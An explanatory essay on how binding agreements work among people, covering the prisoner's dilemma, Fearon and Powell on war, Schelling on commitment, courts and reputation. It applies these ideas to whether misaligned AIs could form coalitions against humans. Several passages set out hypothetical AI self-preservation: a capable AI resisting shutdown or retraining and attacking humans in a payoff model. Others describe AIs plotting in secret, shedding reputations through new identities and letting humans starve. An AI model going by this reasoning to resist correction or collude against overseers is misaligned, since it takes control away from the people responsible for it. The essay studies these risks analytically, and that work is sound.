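# Binding agreements among humans and among AIs: how each works, and how much better AIs might do at forming coalitions

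## What makes an agreement binding

A binding agreement is one that each party will either find it best to keep or be unable to break when the time comes. Most contracts in a modern economy are binding because a court can enforce them. Alliances, conspiracies, cartels and peace treaties usually have no court to enforce them, so the people who make them have looked for substitutes, such as exchanging hostages, marrying into each other's families, staking their reputations or merging into a single body. Economists and political scientists study these arrangements with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

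Some researchers argue that AI systems could bind themselves to one another far better than people can, for instance by inspecting each other's workings. If they are right, this adds to the danger from misaligned AIs, meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with those of the people they should serve. Several such systems, each with its own goals, might form a coalition against humans. A coalition is any group of two or more parties with different aims who act together against a common opponent. Human coalitions often break up, and we need to know why to judge whether AI coalitions would too.

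### Two allies and four outcomes

Suppose two allies, A and B, agree to move against a stronger opponent. Each then keeps the agreement or breaks it without seeing what the other does. If both keep it, they win and gain 60 each. If only one breaks it, that ally gets 90, perhaps because the opponent rewards betrayal, and the other gets 0. If both break it, the plan fails and each gets 30. The units could be money, land or anything else the allies value.

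| | B keeps faith | B breaks faith |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps faith** | A gets 60, B gets 60 | A gets 0, B gets 90 |
| **A breaks faith** | A gets 90, B gets 0 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If A expects B to be loyal, A gets 60 from loyalty and 90 from betrayal. If A expects B to betray, A gets 0 from loyalty and 30 from betrayal. Either way, A does better to betray. B can reason the same way, so both betray and get 30 each, when they could have had 60 each by staying loyal. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Allies can end up in it without being stupid or malicious, and promising loyalty beforehand does not help, because a promise does not change the payoffs.

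The table also shows how large a remedy has to be. Betrayal brings an ally 30 more than keeping faith, whatever the partner does, so any penalty above 30 makes loyalty the better choice. With a fine of 40, betraying a loyal partner brings 50 instead of 90, and mutual betrayal brings each ally −10 instead of 30. Both allies then keep faith, and nobody pays the fine. The fine has to apply to both allies, though. If it applies only to A, then A keeps faith, B betrays, and A gets 0, which is less than the 30 A would get with no fine.

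### Why deals fail

Deals can fail for reasons other than betrayal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, identified the others while asking why rational leaders would ever fight, when war destroys things that they could have divided. In his example, two states dispute a prize of $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting. In general, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as shares of the prize, then any division that gives A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> is better for both than war, as long as neither enjoys gambling for its own sake. To explain a war, we have to identify what kept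 the two sides from settling within that range. We can ask the same about would-be allies who fail to agree, since they also have something to lose.

One obstacle, which A and B face, is a **commitment problem**, in which all parties would gain from a deal but at least one cannot convince the others that it will keep it later. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939. Stalin wanted Finland to give up some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Losing the islands would itself have mattered little, but the Finns refused in large part because they believed that Stalin would use his improved position to press for more, and he had no way to assure them otherwise. Fearon says only that this problem may have caused or contributed to a war that neither side wanted, and he notes that bluffing also complicated the talks.

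**Private information** is what one party knows about its strength or intentions and the others cannot check. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance if it attacked at once. When such estimates add up to more than 100%, the range of acceptable deals can vanish. If each side in the $100 dispute is sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split gives both of them that much. Japan had better intelligence than Russia and a better idea of its own army's quality, but it could not just share what it knew, because the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts and an account of how it planned to win would have helped them stop it. Fearon shows more generally that a rational listener should not be moved by a claim that involves no risk or sacrifice, since a weak state would make the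 same claim as a strong one.

Private information and commitment problems are easy to confuse because both look like a lack of trust. If everyone had known everything, the Russians and the Japanese might have found terms, but A and B would still betray each other. They already know every number in the table, and those numbers give them a reason to betray.

Fearon's remaining explanation for war is that the prize cannot be divided. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold at a time. Fearon considers this the weakest of his explanations because rivals can usually compensate each other with something else, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. When rivals do none of these things, as in the Spanish case, he looks for the reason in domestic politics.

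Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. Suppose the two states toss a coin for the $100. Each expects $50 from the toss and $30 from war, so both should prefer the toss even if the prize can never be split. But the loser gets nothing from the toss, and war is still worth $30 to it, so it fights. The states lack a way to make the loser accept the result, which is a commitment problem. The logic seems right, and it implies that a method of making agreements binding would also settle most quarrels over things that cannot be divided.

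None of these methods helps with a plain **conflict of interest**, in which no division of the gains satisfies everyone, so a deal would fail even if somebody could enforce it. Britain and Germany in 1939 seem to be an example. In Powell's reading, Britain was uncertain about Hitler's aims for years, then grew more confident that it knew them and that he would not accept the most it would concede, and this greater knowledge made war more likely. The example is debatable, because Fearon's argument implies that there should have been some division both sides preferred to a ruinous war, and Powell himself suggests that wars of this sort may have an underlying commitment problem.

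Fearon's range exists because war destroys something, but nothing ensures that two parties gain by joining forces. Suppose that A could win 50 by acting alone and that the opponent would reliably pay B 80 to stay neutral. Together they can win 120, but they need at least 130 to match what they would get separately, so even a perfectly binding contract could not make the alliance worthwhile for both. Partners can therefore have conflicts of interest of a kind that Fearon all but rules out between enemies.

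### The advantage of giving up options

When the problem is commitment, a party can gain by making itself worse off in some circumstances. The economist Thomas Schelling worked this out for bargaining in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which describes the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* quotes the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who later credited Schelling as the first to point out how much the ability to make firm commitments matters.

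A buyer can improve his bargaining position by limiting his own choices. In Schelling's example, a man wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him but would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the man, so the man can't convince him that $16,000 is his limit. The man then makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off. The seller can see this, and has to accept $16,000 or find another buyer.

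The tactic works only if the seller knows about the bet and cannot get it undone. Schelling points out that the seller might offer the third person a small sum to cancel it, so the buyer would be safer betting with many people at once. The tactic is also risky, because if the seller has meanwhile bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, a sale that would have suited both of them falls through.

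The house buyer binds himself to gain an advantage over someone else, and Schelling treats a promise as the same power used for someone else's benefit. Law textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. A lawsuit is a burden, but nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued. Kidnappers and their captives have no comparable way to make a promise enforceable. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to let his captive go, and the captive would gladly swear never to inform on him, but neither can make the oath hold once the captive is free. Schelling suggests that the captive confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper.

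A and B are in the captive's position. Each would be better off if it faced a fine for treachery, since two allies who both face the fine of 40 end up with 60 each instead of 30. Both must bind themselves if they act at the same moment, but Schelling notes that a promise from one is enough if they act in turn. Suppose B moves first, and A has bound itself to be loyal if B is. B then has to choose between 60 for loyalty and 30 for treachery, because A will certainly respond to treachery with treachery. A's promise has to be conditional, because if A bound itself to be loyal whatever B did, B would betray it and take the 90.

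### Coalitions against a stronger opponent

Partners plotting against someone more powerful lack much of what makes ordinary promises hold. They often have to hide, but a commitment works only if the partner can see it, and most ways of showing it to the partner also risk showing it to the opponent. Schelling observes that a pledge of reputation needs publicity, because an audience must know both what someone promised and what he then did. Secrecy also hinders side payments. When firms fix prices illegally, money passing between them may be the evidence that convicts them. The partners may also be unable to tell whether anyone has kept his word. Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot watch the voter mark the paper, so he may have to make payment depend on the result of the election, which many other people also affect.

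No court will enforce the agreement either, because a judge who learns of a conspiracy will punish the members for joining it, whichever of them broke the agreement. The opponent can also increase the reward for betrayal. If it adds 50, betraying a loyal partner brings 140 instead of 90, and the penalty needed to keep the allies loyal rises from just over 30 to more than 80.

The members also differ in strength, and success may change which of them is strong. Powell shows that such a shift can lead to a fight even when nobody hides anything. Let Δ be the rise in one side's chance of winning a fight, and let *d* be the fraction of the prize that the fight would destroy. If both sides care enough about the future, the side that is losing strength does best to attack at once whenever Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If the fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points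 is enough. The rising side would promise to share fairly later, but it will have good reason to break that promise once it is stronger, and its partner can foresee this. Fearon adds that the rising side can sometimes avoid an attack by handing over part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let their rivals make compensating gains in territory.

A coalition against a common opponent naturally ends when it wins. Reputation cannot deter betrayal when there will be no later dealings in which to punish it, which is called the last-move problem. The problem is worst when betrayal destroys the victim. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. The prospect of future dealings does not restrain them, however long they might have remained neighbours, because the victim would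 be dead and could not retaliate.

It is unclear whether AI systems would face the same difficulties with one another. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between AIs and people. He expects it to go badly because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or interpret how they work, and because the systems' power may grow in sudden jumps. Sudden jumps would also unsettle a bargain between two AIs. But two AIs might be able to read each other's decision rules, which no human conspirators have ever done, or replace their separate goals with a single compromise goal, so that neither had a partner to betray. These methods address the 30 that each ally gains by breaking the agreement. It is much less clear what they would do for partners whose demands add up to more than the prize, or for allies whose opponent can outbid them.

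## Contracts, courts and outside guarantors

A and B would no longer gain 30 from treachery if someone outside their agreement punished whoever broke it. This third-party enforcement lets people in countries with working courts trade with strangers they have no other reason to trust. It tends to fail where the stakes are highest, because the parties may be fighting over who will be the enforcer.

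### What a court needs

A penalty deters a breach only if someone notices the breach, a judge can establish that it happened, and the offender loses more than he gained. Suppose the alliance between A and B is lawful and a court will hear their case. Judges make mistakes, so a fine just above 30 is too small. Let *q* be the chance that the judge fines an ally who broke faith, *r* the chance that she fines one who kept it, and *F* the fine. An ally does better by staying loyal only if (*q* − *r*)*F* is more than 30. A judge who is right 80% of the time, whether the ally is guilty or innocent, needs a fine above 50. If she does no better than a coin toss, no fine is large enough, because a loyal ally is as likely to pay it as a traitor. A fine also won't deter an ally who owns nothing the court can take.

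Commercial courts usually order a party that breaks a contract to pay the other roughly what the deal would have brought, rather than a fine. Lawyers call this expectation damages. If B betrays a loyal A, B must hand over 60 of its 90, which leaves B with 30 and A with 60. A loyal ally now gets 60 whatever its partner does, so neither has to guess what the other will do. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a sale. Buyer and seller get 3 each if the sale goes through and 1 each if it doesn't, while someone who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. If the victim can sue, cheating leaves both with 2 after legal costs, so both do better by keeping the deal.

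### Terms that no court can check

A contract is incomplete when it leaves out something that matters, or includes it in terms that no court can verify. Nobody can foresee every contingency, and some breaches can't be proved even when both parties know what happened. Suppose A and B have agreed to attack at dawn with all their strength. A can easily prove a breach if B stays at home. But if B sends half its men and blames bad roads for the rest, A may be certain that B held back, and the judge will still have only A's word against B's. The fine for desertion therefore won't deter B from holding back if doing so brings it 75 instead of 60.

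The parties can tie payment to an outcome a court can verify, such as whether the attack succeeded, but then each bears the risk of bad luck and of the other's failings. They can also agree in advance who will decide whatever the contract leaves open. Ownership does this for physical assets. The owner of a machine decides how to use it in any situation the contract does not cover, so the other party depends on the owner's goodwill.

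### Who restrains the enforcer

Judges have their own interests and may take bribes. B gains 30 by betraying a loyal partner, so beforehand it would pay a judge up to 30. Once it has betrayed the partner and faces a fine of 40, it would pay up to 40 to avoid the fine. The court deters B only if the judge would lose more by taking a bribe than B would pay. Appeal courts, salaries and the threat of dismissal can ensure this, but each depends on someone else being willing to act. Criminal groups that sell enforcement to people who cannot go to court have the same problem in a cruder form.

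Salib and Goldstein cite the historian Pieter Emmer's account of early modern Portugal, where the Inquisition operated largely beyond the control of the king and the nobility. It confiscated all the assets of its victims and used them to find more victims, especially among wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners could not recover loans from a Portuguese merchant whom the Inquisition had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant.

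### Guarantors in civil wars

A country's courts cannot settle a civil war, because the two sides are usually fighting over who will control the state, including its courts. The political scientist Barbara Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that negotiation ended 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20% of civil wars. Most civil wars ended when one side surrendered, was expelled or was exterminated.

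Walter's explanation is a commitment problem. States that make peace can keep their armies, but a government and its rebels must share one country afterwards, and one of them will normally have to disarm or join the other's forces. *Committing to Peace* uses data on every civil war fought between 1940 and 1992 and divides the ending of a war into three steps: starting talks, agreeing terms and carrying them out. The last step is the dangerous one, because fighters who give up their weapons become vulnerable and lose the means of making the other side honour the rest of the treaty. Each side can foresee this, so it may reject terms it would accept if it were sure of surviving them.

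An outside power can offer that assurance by promising to protect whichever side keeps the treaty. Walter's *The Critical Barrier* reports that talks always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the parties' original goals, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed when none did. This pattern rests on few cases. Walter's *Designing Transitions from Civil War* counts 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990, of which 17 reached formal negotiations. In eight of the 17 the parties signed a settlement and carried it out, and in nine they went back to war. If every guaranteed settlement succeeded, there were at most eight of them. Even if guaranteed settlements succeeded only 70% of the time, there would be about a 6% chance that all eight succeeded.

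The count also depends on which wars and which endings a researcher includes. Walter's policy paper *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War* reports that 29% of civil wars since 1940 ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 20% in her article. With so few settlements, reclassifying a handful of wars could change the result.

Outside powers also choose where to make promises. A government may be more willing to risk its soldiers where both sides are already tired of fighting, which would make guarantees look more effective than they are. Guarantees could instead look less effective than they are if outsiders step in only where the parties cannot manage alone. Walter's finding that goals and ethnicity made no difference partly addresses this concern, but it doesn't show how much each side wanted to stop fighting.

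Walter argues in her book that warring groups will carry out a settlement if they get both outside protection while they disarm and a guaranteed share of power in the first postwar government. This seems more plausible than the claim that an outside enforcer is enough, since foreign troops usually leave eventually. Even while the troops stay, the parties have to believe that a distant government will fight to enforce someone else's treaty.

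### Contracts between humans and AIs

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, the philosopher who applied Fearon's model to AIs, ask whether law could prevent conflict between people and misaligned AIs. At present an AI system is its developer's property. It cannot own anything or sue anyone, and the developer may delete it. They expect the developer to want to shut down or retrain a misaligned AI, and a capable AI to resist. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is the prisoner's dilemma of A and B on a larger scale, so both attack.

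Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing left to lose. A contract not to attack does not help either, because if the AI broke it and won, no courts would remain, and if humans broke it, no AI would remain to sue. In a civil war, a foreign power can protect whichever side disarms, but no outside power exists to do this for humanity and the AIs.

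Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or retrained needlessly, while letting owners keep them at work. With their numbers, an AI under this right gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, and its owners get 3,500, compared with 3,000 if they leave it alone. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than 3,000. The right also takes from humans whatever it gives to AIs, so an AI has reason to expect humans to repeal it.

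Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. A court can enforce a deal of that size because the court will still exist after a breach. In their model, each trade brings each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each side's total passes the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. They conclude that both sides would then do better to keep trading.

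They leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just raise the number of trades required. But if the discount is steep, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before it, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds the 5,000 gained by attacking only if *δ* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, that means neither side can discount the future by more than about 20% a year. The discount has to include the risk that the other side will attack or cancel the rights, so a party that put that risk at one in four each year would do better to attack now. The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000 however rich the two sides become. If the winner could seize some of the new wealth, the temptation to attack would grow as the two sides got richer.

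Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side will attack if it expects the other to, because it would then get 1,000 by attacking instead of 0. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and use it in their answer to people who think law is irrelevant to such a struggle. A public grant of rights would show AIs which outcome humans were aiming for, and Salib and Goldstein suggest making the grant before AIs become dangerous.

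They also point to evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But those traders were all human, and none could expect to stop needing the others.

If people have nothing to sell, the argument fails. Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs might hire people even for work that AIs do better. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour still saves $200 by paying an accountant $300 to do it. An AI could be in the lawyer's position if computer chips were its scarcest resource, because people can maintain its servers without using up chips. If energy were scarcest, keeping people alive would use energy the AI needed, and it would do better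 to let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose would fail in that case, and nobody knows which resource will be scarcest.

An AI could also use its property to buy weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference to an AI weak enough to control or strong enough to win without losses, and that an AI in between would attack anyway if it had no rights. They conclude that rights would at worst postpone the fight. They admit that postponing it could be disastrous if the AI used the time to become unbeatable, so they would attach duties to the rights. They would bar AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. AIs might also have to log their use of computing power and give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An AI with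 property would have something to lose by disobeying. But the assumption that an AI without rights would attack comes from payoffs that Salib and Goldstein chose, and they say that other games are possible. If such an AI would have stayed peaceful, giving it money could add to the danger.

### Bargains that shift power

Any bargain with AIs also faces a harder problem that Powell described, which is that a side gaining strength cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Goldstein expects AIs to gain strength because their abilities improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes appear suddenly, and may eventually compound as AIs improve other AIs. Gradual growth is less dangerous because rivals can adjust their terms as they go. A sudden jump leaves the weakening side little time to find allies or reach an agreement, so it may strike first, as Israel did in 1981 when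 it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

Some of the things that humans and AIs would most need to settle are sources of power. If humans let an AI improve itself a little, they make it a little stronger, and an AI that accepts an off-switch makes itself weaker, so each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. Goldstein compares these disputes to the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would gain a decisive military advantage.

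Salib and Goldstein argue that contract rights avoid this trap because trade makes both sides richer. Trade does give both sides more to lose from fighting, but it doesn't stop the stronger party from demanding better terms later. They seem to recognise this, since they would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their workings private. Goldstein would also cap the growth of AI capabilities and limit the use of AIs to improve AIs. The likely enforcers of these limits are human governments, which are themselves parties to the bargain.

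If such a legal system worked, it would also affect coalitions of AIs. An AI that could own property could collect a reward for informing on its partners, and a court could make humans pay it, but no court would enforce its partners' promises. Humans might therefore be able to make the AI more credible offers than its partners could. The AI would still have to believe that the courts would enforce the debt once the plot was over and humans no longer needed its help.

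## Reputation and repeated dealing, and why they fail on the last move

A promise that no court will enforce can still hold if the parties expect to deal with each other again, because whoever breaks it loses the other's cooperation. Much everyday trust depends on this threat. The threat weakens as the relationship nears its end, and it may be of little use to people who plan to seize power together.

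### How much the future has to matter

Suppose that A and B face the choice in the table again and again. Each keeps faith until the other breaks it, and from then on always breaks faith. A loyal ally gets 60 in every round. A traitor gets 90 once and 30 in every later round, so betrayal brings an extra 30 now and costs 30 each time afterwards. As in the trading model of Salib and Goldstein, let each round be worth a fraction *δ* of the one before it, to allow for impatience and for the risk that the relationship ends. Endless loyalty is worth 60/(1 − *δ*), and betrayal is worth 90 + 30*δ*/(1 − *δ*), so loyalty is at least as good when

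*δ* ≥ (90 − 60)/(90 − 30) = 0.5.

A perfectly patient ally will therefore stay loyal if it always thinks there is at least a 50% chance of another round. If the opponent adds 50 to the reward for betrayal, *δ* has to be at least 0.73. If B can instead betray A for two rounds before A notices, *δ* has to be at least 0.71.

A high enough *δ* makes loyalty possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each ally expects the other to betray in every round, each does best to betray in every round. The threat to retaliate must also be believable. A victim who betrays forever in return gets only 30 a round when it could get 60 by making peace, and a traitor who expects forgiveness has little to fear.

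### Unravelling from a known last round

Now suppose both allies know that the alliance will last exactly ten rounds. In the tenth round there are no later dealings to lose, so both betray. In the ninth, each knows that the other will betray in the tenth whatever happens now, so loyalty brings no later reward and both betray then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so each ally ends up with 300 instead of 600. It would also apply if both knew that the alliance would last exactly a thousand rounds.

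People in experiments often cooperate for much of a repeated game even when they know which round is the last. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that selfish, rational players could do the same if one of them had a small doubt about the other. Suppose B thinks there is a small chance that A can only play tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies whatever B did in the previous round. A is in fact selfish and rational. If A betrays B, B learns this, and the two then betray each other in every remaining round. While many rounds remain, A would lose more from that than it would gain from a single betrayal, so it behaves as a tit-for-tat player would. B expects A to return cooperation whichever kind of player A is, and so has good reason to cooperate too.

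The number of rounds with any betrayal has an upper limit that depends on the size of B's doubt, not on the length of the game. With the payoffs of A and B and a doubt of 10%, the proof guarantees loyalty while more than 83 rounds remain, provided the players do not settle into a pattern worse for both than another they could sustain. With a doubt of 1%, the figure is 803. Kreps and colleagues say their limits are loose, so cooperation could last much longer than the proof guarantees.

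Their proof implies that while A does best to imitate a loyal player, A's good behaviour does not change B's estimate of the chance that A is really loyal. Years of faithful service during that period therefore give someone choosing a partner no evidence of what A will do at the end.

Cooperation can survive even if both players know that the other is calculating, as long as this is not common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. A may keep pretending not to be calculating without fooling B, and B may pretend to be fooled in the hope that A hasn't realized this. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible.

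### When cooperation collapses in the laboratory

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) had New York University students play games of known length, changing partners after each game. In the version closest to the dilemma of A and B, each game lasted eight rounds, and most students played 30 games. In each round, two cooperators got 51 units each and two traitors got 39 each. If only one player betrayed the other, the traitor got 63 and the victim got 22.

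In the first 15 games, 80% of choices in the first round were cooperative, compared with 9% in the last round. In the later games, the figures were 88% and 3%. Cooperation typically lasted six rounds in early games and four or five in later ones. Among pairs who had cooperated in the first round, the most common round for the first betrayal became earlier by about one round for every ten games. The students seem to have discovered backward induction very slowly, by learning to betray just before they expected their partners to.

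Cooperation fared worse in four-round games. With the same payoffs, 49% cooperated in the first round of the early games and 45% in the later ones. Embrey and colleagues attribute the difference to how confident a player must be to risk cooperating. Suppose A expects B either to betray from the start or to stay loyal until betrayed, and A must choose between the same two plans. With eight rounds, A does better to start loyal if it thinks B is at least 14% likely to be loyal. With four rounds, the threshold is 33%, because A has fewer rounds to recover the loss from trusting a traitor.

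They also simulated 1,000 games, using estimates of how each student learned. In the favourable eight-round version, first-round cooperation was still above 80% in the last game, though it was slowly declining. In the other three versions, which had fewer rounds or a bigger temptation to defect, it soon fell below 10%.

Earlier experiments fit this pattern. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly, using ten-round games, and found that it predicted play well. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that first-round cooperation rose from 36% in the first game to 86% in the last, while last-round cooperation fell from 14% to zero. But they also found that players' beliefs shifted a good deal from game to game, which the model leaves out.

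Betraying a loyal partner earned a student in the New York experiment about four or five cents. People might betray sooner for a larger prize, or they might think harder about whom to trust. Conspirators also rarely get 30 attempts to learn, and the students in the favourable version cooperated in only 48% of their choices in their first game.

### The Maghribi traders

A traitor may not care about losing one partner if there are plenty of others. The threat is stronger when everyone who hears of the betrayal refuses to deal with the traitor. If A deals with four partners in every round and would lose the trust of all four by betraying one, *δ* needs to be only 0.2.

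The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who operated around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Old Cairo might send goods to an agent in Palermo, who could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that the traders formed what he called a coalition, whose members employed only one another as agents and never hired an agent who had cheated any member. In his account, merchants had reason to shun even a cheat who had never harmed them, because an agent with a clean record has more to lose and can be kept honest with lower pay.

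The evidence comes mainly from letters that the traders' community discarded in a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo. Greif's main case is Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, who was accused of embezzling another trader's money. Greif says merchants as far away as Sicily then stopped using him as an agent.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, replied that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed. They pointed out that the traders often drew up formal partnerships alongside their informal dealings and could take disputes to Jewish or Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. They also argued that the accusation against Abūn arose in a court, and that the merchants who rebuked him were 315 miles away, much closer than Sicily.

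In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts. In the secondary works his critics cite, he counted only four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. He also argued that *majlis*, the word translated as "court" in Abūn's letter, could mean any place where people gathered. Abūn complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that no one would go into business with him.

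Edwards and Ogilvie had meanwhile objected that the surviving papers cannot show how often traders went to court. That seems right, and it limits what Greif can infer from the shortage of court cases. In the later version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements. Abūn's case makes it likely that merchants sometimes shunned a man who had not cheated them. It is much less certain that the whole community did so as a rule. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, says that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network, so this punishment could fall on people whom others had found innocent.

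Edwards and Ogilvie also stress how much information such a system needs, since news of a breach has to reach the whole group quickly and accurately. The traders could write to one another about a cheat, but conspirators who did so would risk exposing the plot.

### Loyalty among states

Governments often assume that if they abandon one ally, the others will trust them less. US President Lyndon Johnson said that if the United States were driven from Vietnam, no nation could have the same confidence in American promises again. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer doubts this. He argues that allies attribute a state's loyalty to circumstances, so the state does not gain a reputation for loyalty. They may attribute disloyalty to its character, but even then they do not always expect it to happen again.

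*What Allies Want* (Henry 2020) argues that both sides are wrong about what allies look for, which is a partner whose interests match their own. In Henry's account, this sometimes means wanting the partner to be disloyal to someone else. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, American officials worried about seeming disloyal to Nationalist China, but most of America's other allies feared a wider war and urged the United States to make the Nationalists withdraw from the disputed territories.

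Statistical studies find a limited penalty for breaking alliances. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (Narang and LeVeck, 2019) reviews earlier research on the subject. Douglas Gibler found that states with a record of honouring their commitments are more likely to find new allies, and Michaela Mattes found that partners write more precise treaties with states that have proved unreliable. In Narang and LeVeck's own data, which cover 1919 to 2001, unreliable states still found allies, but more often in pacts with several members, where one member's desertion does less damage. States with unreliable partners also signed more alliances as insurance. Part of this penalty may have other causes, because states that break treaties may differ from others in ways that would have affected their alliances anyway. If the penalty is real, it worsens a state's alliance options but falls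 short of the ostracism that Greif describes.

### When the prize is power

Suppose A and B have dealt with each other for years over ordinary stakes, with *δ* = 0.9. If either betrayed the other, the betrayer would gain 30 but lose 270 in future dealings. They then plan to seize power, which multiplies every number in the table by 100. Betraying a loyal partner now brings an extra 3,000, so the threat of losing 270 is no longer enough to deter it.

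The threat works again if victory makes later dealings just as valuable, because B would then stand to lose 27,000. But A can impose that loss only if it survives the betrayal with enough power to retaliate. B will stay loyal only if it thinks the chance of this is above about 11%, or higher still if B could also take A's share of everything afterwards. Someone who gains control of the army and the police can make retaliation very unlikely. The last-move problem is therefore worst where the plan is most successful, and it is one reason why winning coalitions break up after a victory.

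A wider reputation helps a usurper's partners less than it helped merchants. A trader who cheats one of his four partners risks losing all four. If he cheats all four at once, he gains four times as much, and *δ* again has to be at least 0.5 to keep him honest. A usurper can likewise cheat all his partners at home at once. Foreign governments would survive to judge him, but if Henry is right, they will care mainly about whether his interests match theirs. Partners who foresee this have a reason to betray early, for example by selling the plan to the ruler before anyone else does.

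### Reputation among AIs

Reputation might be even less reliable among AI systems than among people, because software can copy itself to other machines, hide, or come back under a new name, while a person has one body that others can find and punish. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses markets in which AI agents can replace their identities, and concludes that reputation alone may fail to discipline them when a new identity costs little. In the running example, a new identity that costs less than 30 makes betrayal profitable however long the relationship would have lasted.

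Partners can increase this loss by distrusting newcomers. With *δ* = 0.9, a returning traitor who gets 30 instead of 60 for one round loses only 27, which is too little to deter betrayal. Over two rounds the traitor loses about 51, which is enough, but every honest newcomer loses the same amount.

A familiar name is also weak evidence of who is behind it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes how an operator could escape a bad reputation by deploying swarms of cloned agents or replacing the model behind an agent. It proposes cryptographically binding an agent's identity to the model actually running, which it says existing systems do not do. Operators can also use fake identities to build a good reputation. A shared registry of AI agents, in operation on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, lets agents rate one another. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements on several blockchains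 in which a single perfect rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90.

These may be early faults in systems that could eventually outperform human gossip. Software can log its dealings in detail and share the log at once, far faster than a letter could travel from Palermo to Old Cairo. Copying could also help victims, because if partners can confirm that two agents run the same weights, a betrayal by one is evidence about the other, though identical models may behave differently under different instructions. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) reviews work in which reputation spread by gossip stabilised cooperation among agents even when feedback was noisy. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes separate records for different kinds of work, with explicit rules for how others verify it, but lists the treatment of newcomers and keeping up with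 agents that adapt to cheat the system as unsolved problems.

Misaligned AIs could not use a public registry to plot against humans, since humans could read it. They would need a secret one, with fewer members and no outsiders to check it. They may also have short futures, because developers retire and retrain models. An AI that cared about events after its retirement could still value a good reputation if its successors inherited both its goals and its record.

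Even a perfect record covers only past conduct, and Kreps and colleagues showed that a calculating player can keep one until the end approaches. AIs that understood each other better than people do might find it harder to cooperate here. If each could be certain that the other was merely calculating, and both knew which round was the last, they would lose the uncertainty that allows human players to cooperate for most of the game.

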